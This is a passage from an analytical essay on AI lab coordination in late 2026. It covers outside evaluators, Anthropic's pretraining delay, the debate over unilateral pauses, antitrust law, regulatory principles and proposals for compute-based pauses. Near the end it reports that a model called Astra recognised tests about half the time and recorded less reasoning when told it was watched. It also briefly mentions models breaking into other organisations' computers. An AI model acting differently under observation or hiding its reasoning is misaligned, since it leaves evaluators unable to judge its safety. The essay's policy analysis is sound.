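| **Publication** | METR can publish, and can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can publish subject to redactions, but Transluce can't report publicly on internal-only models |
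| **Checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments** | Yes | Not part of the four projects |

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, while Transluce's first project lasts six weeks. METR had asked to investigate OpenAI's internal incidents, but its first project covers misbehaviour in one large training run. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also said the company was retreating from Altman's promise of employee-like access. They may have had a grievance, but OpenAI's own description of the projects supports their main point. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors haggle over small improvements in access and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

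Anthropic kept more of its promise, though not all of it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays for the work and with which it already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. SecureBio, which is reviewing the part of Anthropic's risk report on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

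METR's first results suggest that its access was worth having. In November it reported that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for a slowdown two months earlier. But thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* explains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold progress back, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk.

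Like most of the conditional cooperators in Zurich, OpenAI therefore followed the example but gave somewhat less. Anthropic's example may not have been the only cause, and OpenAI might have done less without the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of 29 September in which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and others accepted outside auditors. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way of meeting that accord.

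### Six weeks without pretraining

Anthropic then made a larger sacrifice. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage of building a model, when it learns its basic abilities from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour fits what people intend. It also wanted to protect the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft.

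The delay did not depend on rivals doing the same. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei denied that a security incident had caused it and said Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's voluntary wait is less than a quarter as long.

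Anthropic gave up staff time as well. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It had also set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Some of this work has a private benefit, because the same protections keep competitors from stealing Anthropic's trade secrets.

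Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A full stop of six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time, though far from all.

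Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay was a sacrifice. In the discussion below *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and been about to use the time and computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham after such a public statement. METR's staff inside the company could settle the question if their access covers the training schedule and Anthropic lets them publish what they find.

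### OpenAI's statement of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI systems may exceed human intelligence and requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each new capability level. They also said that OpenAI was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. They wanted shared standards so that progress could continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*.

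OpenAI had probably prepared most of the statement beforehand, although the timing makes it look like a reply. 30 November was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had presented the part of the plan about perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, on 22 November, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive. Amodei praised the measure in his essay as a step towards a common yardstick, so here he was responding to OpenAI.

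OpenAI gives up some secrecy by publishing these figures, but doing so doesn't slow its training. Outsiders can't check the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code, and Pachocki conceded that they are hard to compare between companies. Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but they didn't say who would verify that companies kept to the limits or what the penalty would be for breaking them.

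By then, other rivals had offered mostly statements of support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both backed Amodei's September essay. Musk's entire endorsement was "Dario is right", which did not commit xAI to anything.

### Prices, revenue and staff

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45. Other news was also moving the price, so the rise alone doesn't show that investors rewarded restraint. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November in a record-breaking offering at $83 a share. Profile's Russian report, *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, says that the price fell to $73.85 on 25 November and then started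 to recover. By the last close before the announcement, it had risen 24 per cent from that low, to $91.88.

On 30 November, the brokerage Yorkville Ives began covering Anthropic with a favourable rating, and the company joined an MSCI share index, which leads some funds to buy its shares automatically. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the outlet's article, reports both events. Because of them, nobody can isolate the effect of the delay on the share price. The rise suggests, though, that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

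Any loss of revenue would come later. The same article cites Yahoo Finance's view that if the delay ran past January, the effects might appear in the second half of 2027. We therefore can't use sales figures from late 2026 to measure how much revenue the delay cost. We also can't use them to show that OpenAI or Google profited from it, because both were still competing against models Anthropic had already trained.

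The evidence on hiring comes mainly from Amodei. He says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice drew them. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. If he is right, a company that skimps on safety has to pay more to attract the same people, so Anthropic's conduct changes its rivals' payoffs as well as their beliefs.

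### Was it a race to the top?

Amodei calls this process the "Race to the Top". He means using talent, customers and publicity to pull other companies towards better practices, and he insists that he does not mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He admits there is a tension, because the method works best for the leading company, and a company that stays in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

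thezvi doubts that the bargain is a good one. If even Anthropic's standards are far too low, other companies may copy its speed along with its precautions and leave everyone in more danger. He also suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The companies that lost them would then get a false idea of what attracts staff.

Shared pressure, rather than Anthropic's example, could also explain the record. The September promises came after a summer in which several companies' models had broken into other organisations' computers, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. These events put every developer under pressure at once. If that pressure was the main cause, Anthropic and OpenAI would have moved together even if neither had influenced the other.

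Self-interest could have had a similar effect. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower race, and a leader has the most to gain if everyone holds their position. *Semafor* editor Reed Albergotti argues that slowing down suits the companies financially, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last and investors want to see a profit. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a pause can be in the leader's interest. This explanation is less convincing for the November delay, which Anthropic announced after the share sale. The company could have impressed investors with less effort than moving more than a hundred people off other work.

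OpenAI's promise on evaluators is the best evidence for Amodei's claim, because OpenAI matched a specific new measure on the day Anthropic announced it. The earlier spread of written policies is also consistent with the claim, though governments were asking for them. But escape clauses spread too. Within seven months of Anthropic's October 2024 revision, the published policies of all three leading developers allowed them to do less if their rivals did less.

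## The argument over a unilateral pause

In the autumn of 2026, people who thought advanced AI might kill everyone disagreed publicly about whether a company that believes this should stop developing it before its rivals do. Scott Alexander, who wrote *Meditations on Moloch*, started the argument with his essay "Against SURA". SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the three demands that Alexander groups under this name, which apply to those worried about the dangers: companies should stop work, employees should quit even if they work on safety, and countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress. Each should do so even if it expects others to keep racing.

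Alexander is open to a pause in principle. In March 2026 he published a dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. One speaker keeps proposing a pause that the United States and China would both join and monitor. The other keeps responding as if the pause would be unilateral, saying that America can't pause while China races ahead. "Against SURA" supports the mutual pause and argues against the unilateral one.

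### A lead to spend later

Alexander calls the pursuit of a global pause Plan A and everything else Plan C. He thinks Plan A is best but will probably fail, so humanity's chances depend largely on how well Plan C goes. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, breaks Plan C into steps in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026). The more cautious companies would race now to build the largest lead they can. When AI is about to become dangerously powerful, they would agree among themselves to pause. They would use the time to make one system safe and release it just before the less cautious companies catch up.

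Alexander's main objection to SURA is that a cautious company that stops today will have no lead to use later. thezvi rejects most of the essay but agrees that a global pause is the best plan and that much of the hope lies in the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on how much stopping would do for a global pause. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause if the company keeps going, and *x* the amount that stopping would add to it. Let *a* be the chance that humanity survives if there is a global pause. Without one, let *c* be the chance of survival if the cautious company keeps its lead, and *k* the chance if it has stopped. Stopping improves the overall chance of survival when

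*x*(*a* − *k*) > (1 − *p*)(*c* − *k*).

The left side is the value of making a global pause more likely, and the right side is the harm from losing the lead, which matters only where no global pause was coming anyway. The next table uses invented numbers, with *p* at 10 per cent and *a* at 95 per cent.

| Outlook and act | Survival without a global pause, lead kept | Survival without a global pause, after the act | Extra chance of a global pause needed |
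|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimist, stopping outright** | 75% | 65% | 30 points |
| **Optimist, short pause** | 75% | 73% | 8 points |
| **Pessimist, stopping outright** | 15% | 10% | 5 points |

To favour stopping, the optimist needs to believe that one company's decision would raise the chance of a global pause from 10 to 40 per cent, which is a lot to expect. The pessimist needs only a rise to about 15 per cent, because the lead the company gives up was unlikely to save anyone. Two people can therefore agree about how rivals would respond and still disagree about stopping. Alexander, who puts the overall risk of disaster at 25 per cent, is close to the optimist. He also believes that SURA would make a global pause *less* likely. If so, *x*, the change in the chance of a pause, is negative, and stopping is the wrong choice on both the optimist's and the pessimist's estimates. thezvi expects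 a little more SURA to make a pause more likely, though he accepts that extreme versions could do harm.

### Is a global pause out of reach?

The chance of a global pause depends partly on what people do about it. thezvi argues that informing the public and educating politicians help with both plans, though not equally. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace writes that people around her worry too much about stopping AI more than necessary. She thinks a society that stopped would be very unlikely to forget to start again. She compares them to someone on fire who won't let anybody put out the flames for fear of never getting warm again. She also doubts that involving the public is very dangerous.

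These are good reasons to raise awareness, but they don't show that a company has to stop to do so. A company still at the frontier may get more attention from a government than one that has left. But people may find a warning easier to believe from someone who has acted on it.

A more awkward problem for Plan A is that not all the leading companies would want it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in his November essay. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. The first reason disappears if authoritarian states pause too, but the other two remain.

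thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore wants Amodei to answer a question that Alexander had put to the companies' leaders, whether they would want a pause if it included all the relevant parties. A leader who answers yes has the preferences of a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, where agreement could make everyone better off. A leader who answers no is in the deadlock game, and has nothing to gain from assurances about rivals. The answer would cost little to give and bind nobody, but it would tell other companies whether there was any point in making an offer.

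### Is the fallback any good?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, put this objection to Alexander in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. Habryka found it wild to expect anyone to solve alignment, the problem of making an AI's aims fit ours, with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Alexander had given a really good version of Plan C a chance of over 90 per cent. He said he started from his overall risk of 25 per cent and assumed that a world with such a good plan would have a little less than half that risk. His figures are consistent with each other, but this reasoning leaves out what researchers could get done in 6 to 12 months, which was Habryka's question.

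thezvi lists other ways the fallback could fail. The companies might do the safety work badly, since he has a low opinion of how they perform now. The method itself, stringing together partial fixes until AI can take over the research, might not work even if they do it well. And even a company that succeeded might have no acceptable plan for what to do with the result. None of this proves that Plan C is hopeless, and thezvi says he is unsure. But each problem lowers *c*, and so lowers the value of the lead that a company would give up by stopping.

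Racing to gain a lead also leaves everyone less time to prepare. Suppose a cautious company's racing brings dangerous systems forward by eight months and gives it a four-month lead to spend on safety. Everyone then has four fewer months to prepare than if it had never raced. Racing might still be worthwhile, because researchers could learn more about safety from a month of work on a nearly dangerous system than from several months on today's systems. In response to claims like this, thezvi says people should state how much time racing uses up and what that time is worth.

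Plan C also requires a company that has raced for years to recognise the right moment to stop, and to stop then, when doing so would hurt it most. If the company never uses its lead for safety, the lead doesn't benefit anyone else. The record so far isn't encouraging, because Anthropic weakened its own pledge to pause.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause roughly like the short one in the table. He accuses Alexander of attacking a weak version of the idea, and says Alexander admits this deep into his own essay. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped all frontier training runs, and perhaps smaller capability experiments too. It moves the affected staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the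 company resumes training.

The company also decides for itself what counts as pausing. Irving thinks this apparent loophole makes the pause much easier to carry out, because the company can draw the line along its existing teams and projects. The company would then invite other companies and countries to help tighten the definition, much as Osgood's Cold War plan paired each small step with an invitation.

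Irving also disputes that a company would find it easier to promise to pause if others pause than to pause unilaterally. A company that makes the conditional promise doesn't have to act until the condition is met, but it then has to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, interpreted with game theory. Irving says companies don't tend to act on evidence of that kind. Anthropic, for example, would have to decide whether a quiet month at Google was a pause, a gap between training runs or a bluff.

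This objection partly applies to Irving's own plan, because a company that resumes if nobody follows also has to judge whether anybody has. But a company waiting for its condition to be met keeps training while it is unsure, which keeps the race going. A company that has already paused has taken a step its rivals can see, and it has to make an embarrassing announcement to start again. The risk is that it keeps extending an unanswered pause, as Gorbachev did for a year and a half after 1985. Announcing an end date in advance would limit the loss.

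Anthropic's November delay looks like Irving's plan, but it lacks the part meant to influence rivals. Anthropic didn't offer to extend the delay if OpenAI or Google also stopped, so it gave them no additional reason to stop.

### Acting as you would want everyone to act

Buterin objects to the reasoning behind the fallback, Plan C. He compares it to a post by an American entrepreneur who wanted the United States to dominate AI. He writes that the two are very different in tone but give the same instructions: powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good ones, so we should build it first. Any developer that thinks well of itself can follow this reasoning, and if they all do, they will create the race that each says it is trying to prevent.

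He applies a test from Alexander's own writing in the 2010s, which he admired. Under that test, people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Alexander used to recommend "asymmetric weapons", such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right. He contrasted them with violence, which works equally well for everybody. A head start in AI helps a good developer and a bad one equally, so by that standard Plan C is a symmetric weapon.

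The test counts against racing, but it doesn't favor stopping unilaterally over stopping on the condition that others do. The race would end if every developer stopped unconditionally, but also if every developer followed the rule "stop as long as the others stop" and expected the rest to comply. The two rules differ when somebody breaks them, and a test that assumes everyone complies is little help in that case.

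*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the most cautious companies. He accepts that those companies may fail to arrange one, but denies that the next step is then to press the better side to surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to stop fighting a war it wanted to avoid, or a country to scrap all its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He also wouldn't ask decent people to leave Twitter to everyone else, or the Democrats, whom he considers the lesser evil, to drop out of an election.

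Ben Pace's counter-examples change one feature of these cases. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia is arming to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a social media platform is killing its users, and a rival group builds an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe once everyone has joined. Pace asks whether anyone should reward the second group in each case.

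The two sets of analogies differ in what happens if the better side wins. Nobody thinks a Ukrainian victory carries a large chance of destroying Ukraine. Pace's cases fit better if a careful developer's system is nearly as likely to cause a disaster as a careless one's, and Alexander's fit better if it is far safer. Pace's Mexican example also takes the viewpoint of a government, which can arrest both militias. An employee or a company can't stop its rivals that way, so the example is a better argument for passing a law than for resigning.

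The nuclear analogy supports Alexander less than it seems to. He is right that no country should be expected to disarm completely in front of armed enemies, but Irving is defending a smaller step. Countries have taken unilateral steps of that size while keeping what they needed to deter an attack, as Bush did in 1991.

### What each act changes for rivals

The debate covers four acts that affect a rival in different ways, though people sometimes treat them as stronger and weaker forms of the same thing.

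| Act | What it changes for rivals | Loss if nobody follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping outright** | They face one competitor fewer, whatever they do | The company's whole lead |
| **Time-limited pause** | They gain some time, but racing on brings the competitor back | The length of the pause |
| **Pledge to stop if all others do** | The last company to refuse knows that it is keeping the race going | Almost nothing |
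| **Quitting as an employee** | They may find recruits or face tougher rules, depending on who listens | The job, and a voice inside the company |

An outright stop can persuade rivals to stop too in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma or chicken. The limited pause and the pledge depend on what rivals do, so they can persuade even a rival that would rather race alone than pause together, if that rival prefers a joint pause to a joint race.

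A company can easily pledge to pause if all its rivals do, but that condition is hard to meet. If it has four rivals, and each is independently 70 per cent likely to join, the chance that all four do is only 24 per cent. One careless developer far behind the others could block the pause. The company could make its pledge depend only on rivals close enough to overtake it during the pause, but it would then have to name them and reconsider the list as others caught up.

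Resignations have their effect mainly by influencing people outside the company. thezvi thinks people who quit major AI companies while raising the alarm obviously help bring a pause closer, and that the open question is how much they help. The warning from the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September came days before new safety promises, but it also followed so many other incidents that nobody can say what it contributed.

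When objectors quit, a company has fewer staff left to oppose an unsafe release. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 technical staff would object to one. If 100 of them leave, and a tenth of their replacements would object, the share of objectors falls from 20 per cent to 11. Whether the departures do more good than harm also depends on the job. Someone who makes models more capable takes that skill out of the race, at least until a rival hires them, whereas the departure of someone who tests models for danger removes a safeguard. Alexander objects that SURA asks both to quit, and his criticism seems right, unless the safety researcher's warning would change more than their work does.

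### Why rivals can't simply agree

Plan C needs the cautious companies to agree on a pause at the critical moment. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains why they don't simply trust each other to pause. Each week that one company pauses, the others can release better models and attract its customers, investors and researchers. A binding agreement would remove the fear of losing them, but it might be illegal in the United States.

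Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to rivals who agree to limit output, and an agreement to delay better products resembles that. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. An AI pause would differ in being a safety measure rather than a delay to one, but good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding by its members. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

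A company that pauses on its own doesn't break the rules against agreements between competitors, because it has made no agreement. The debate mostly overlooks this legal advantage of unilateral pauses. A public promise to stop if rivals do is less clearly safe. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, with using a public earnings call to offer its only competitor a truce on prices. An AI company could say that its offer is about safety and address it to governments, but the resemblance to Valassis's offer could still raise legal concerns.

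Companies have legal ways to coordinate. They may lobby together for a law that would slow all of them down. They can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a particular agreement, although a favourable answer doesn't stop private parties from suing. Congress could also grant an exemption. All these routes take time, so companies that plan to agree on a pause at the last moment would need to start the legal work well before then.

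### Rules for every developer in one country

An earlier attempt to get everyone to stop together relied on persuasion. In March 2023 an open letter called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports more than 1,000 signatories. The letter called for a verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't act. No leading company paused. The signatures showed developers that many experts were worried, but didn't change the payoff from training the next model.

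Amodei's November essay proposes principles for an AI law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists five, which would apply to companies with models at or near the frontier.

| Principle | What it would change for a developer |
|---|---|
| **Risk assessments before training, internal use and release, with disclosure of serious incidents** | Others learn about dangers it might have kept quiet |
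| **Tests and audits by the government or approved outsiders** | The authorities can block a system that poses unacceptable risks |
| **Independent evaluators with access close to an employee's** | It finds it harder to claim precautions it hasn't taken |
| **A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps improve the next one** | Hurrying gains it less time |
| **Safety standards that rise with capability** | It has to invest in safety in order to keep advancing |

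The waiting period comes closest to a speed limit. Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each generation with the help of the last. A 75-day wait would stretch the cycle to 195 days and cut the pace by 38 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during the wait. If the rule covered only models that advance the frontier, it would also delay the leader while followers caught up. A rule based on a fixed level of capability would treat leader and followers alike, though each would reach that level at a different time.

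Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and says complying with it shouldn't protect a company that fails to take reasonable care. thezvi agrees with both points but doubts whether the assessments and audits would be effective, because a company that wanted to evade a required risk report could follow the wording of the requirement without serving its purpose. He says Anthropic already has one safety document for California's AI law and a separate policy that it treats as the real one.

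Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. If the United States passed such a ban alone, that would be the national version of SURA that Alexander opposes. Amodei's law would be unilateral too, since it wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but it would give up less of the American lead. thezvi notes that Amodei also supports three bills on chips, because he thinks the United States has other ways to hold China back.

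Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation has largely stalled in Congress, where Republicans have followed President Trump in resisting it. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### Agreeing on where the line is

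Any threshold needs a measure that all the companies accept. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has proposed perplexity, and the company has published its own models' figures, as thezvi reports in *AI #197*. A language model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text. Perplexity is

exp(−average of log *q*),

where *q* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Lower is better, so regulators could require a developer to show that its safeguards are adequate before it trains a model below a given figure.

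The weak point of Fudenberg and Koh's model was that a company that wanted to race could move the threshold. A shared perplexity limit would make this harder. But two companies can get different perplexity figures from equally good models if they test on different texts or divide words into different pieces. An independent evaluator could fix this by using a secret test text and scoring per character. Later training would be harder to deal with, because it can make a model much better at tasks such as hacking without making it better at predicting text. If the law limited only perplexity, developers would have a reason to put more effort into that training.

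Tests of a finished model may not show whether it is dangerous. Rodriguez recounts that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. The testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Checking that a company has stopped training is easier than checking that what it trained is safe, which is an argument for simple limits, even if they are cruder.

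### Removing the option to train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" on training frontier AI models. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, described it to Nautilus. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but can't practically train new ones. People could keep using today's AI while frontier training stopped for perhaps ten years. The pause would limit what developers can do, so it would work even on those that preferred to race.

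In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group argue that the supply chain makes this feasible. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and needs mirrors from a single German firm. Someone training a small model on one computer might escape notice. But to go far beyond current frontier models, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that they were doing something else.

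That number would fall as training methods improved. If an evader needed 300,000 chips at the start and the requirement dropped by two-thirds every year, about 11,000 would be enough after three years and 1,200 after five. The group accepts that the length of a workable pause depends on such gains. A pause might slow them, since fewer people would be training large models, but it couldn't undo what researchers already know. Governments would also have to retire existing training chips, or keep them under supervision, before inspectors could ease their checks.

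### What the two governments want

The hardest part is getting the governments to agree. Nautilus says that the United States and China have both refused to slow AI through regulation. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI strategy "Winning the Race". China regulates the output of its public AI services and proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation that year, but it has not offered to limit how capable its models become.

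The supporter of a pause in Astral Codex Ten argues that China has the stronger incentive to accept one because it is losing the race. That isn't obvious, because a freeze would also preserve the leader's advantage, and countries that are behind have refused such deals before. China and France stayed out of the 1963 test ban, when they were far behind the countries that drafted it in nuclear weapons. An agreement might have to offer China something beyond American restraint, such as access to the best existing models.

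Under the dialogue's proposal, each country would monitor the other's data centres, and the two would agree in advance on a red line that would start the pause and green lines that would end it. The two governments could build the monitoring system before either had to give anything up. The plan suits countries that don't yet think a pause is necessary but might change their minds after an accident.

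One country could begin the monitoring alone, as the Soviet Union did when it admitted American seismometers in 1986. A government that opened a few large data centres to foreign inspectors would lose some secrecy but no computing power. It would also find out whether inspectors can tell a training run from ordinary use, which both sides would need to know before signing an agreement.
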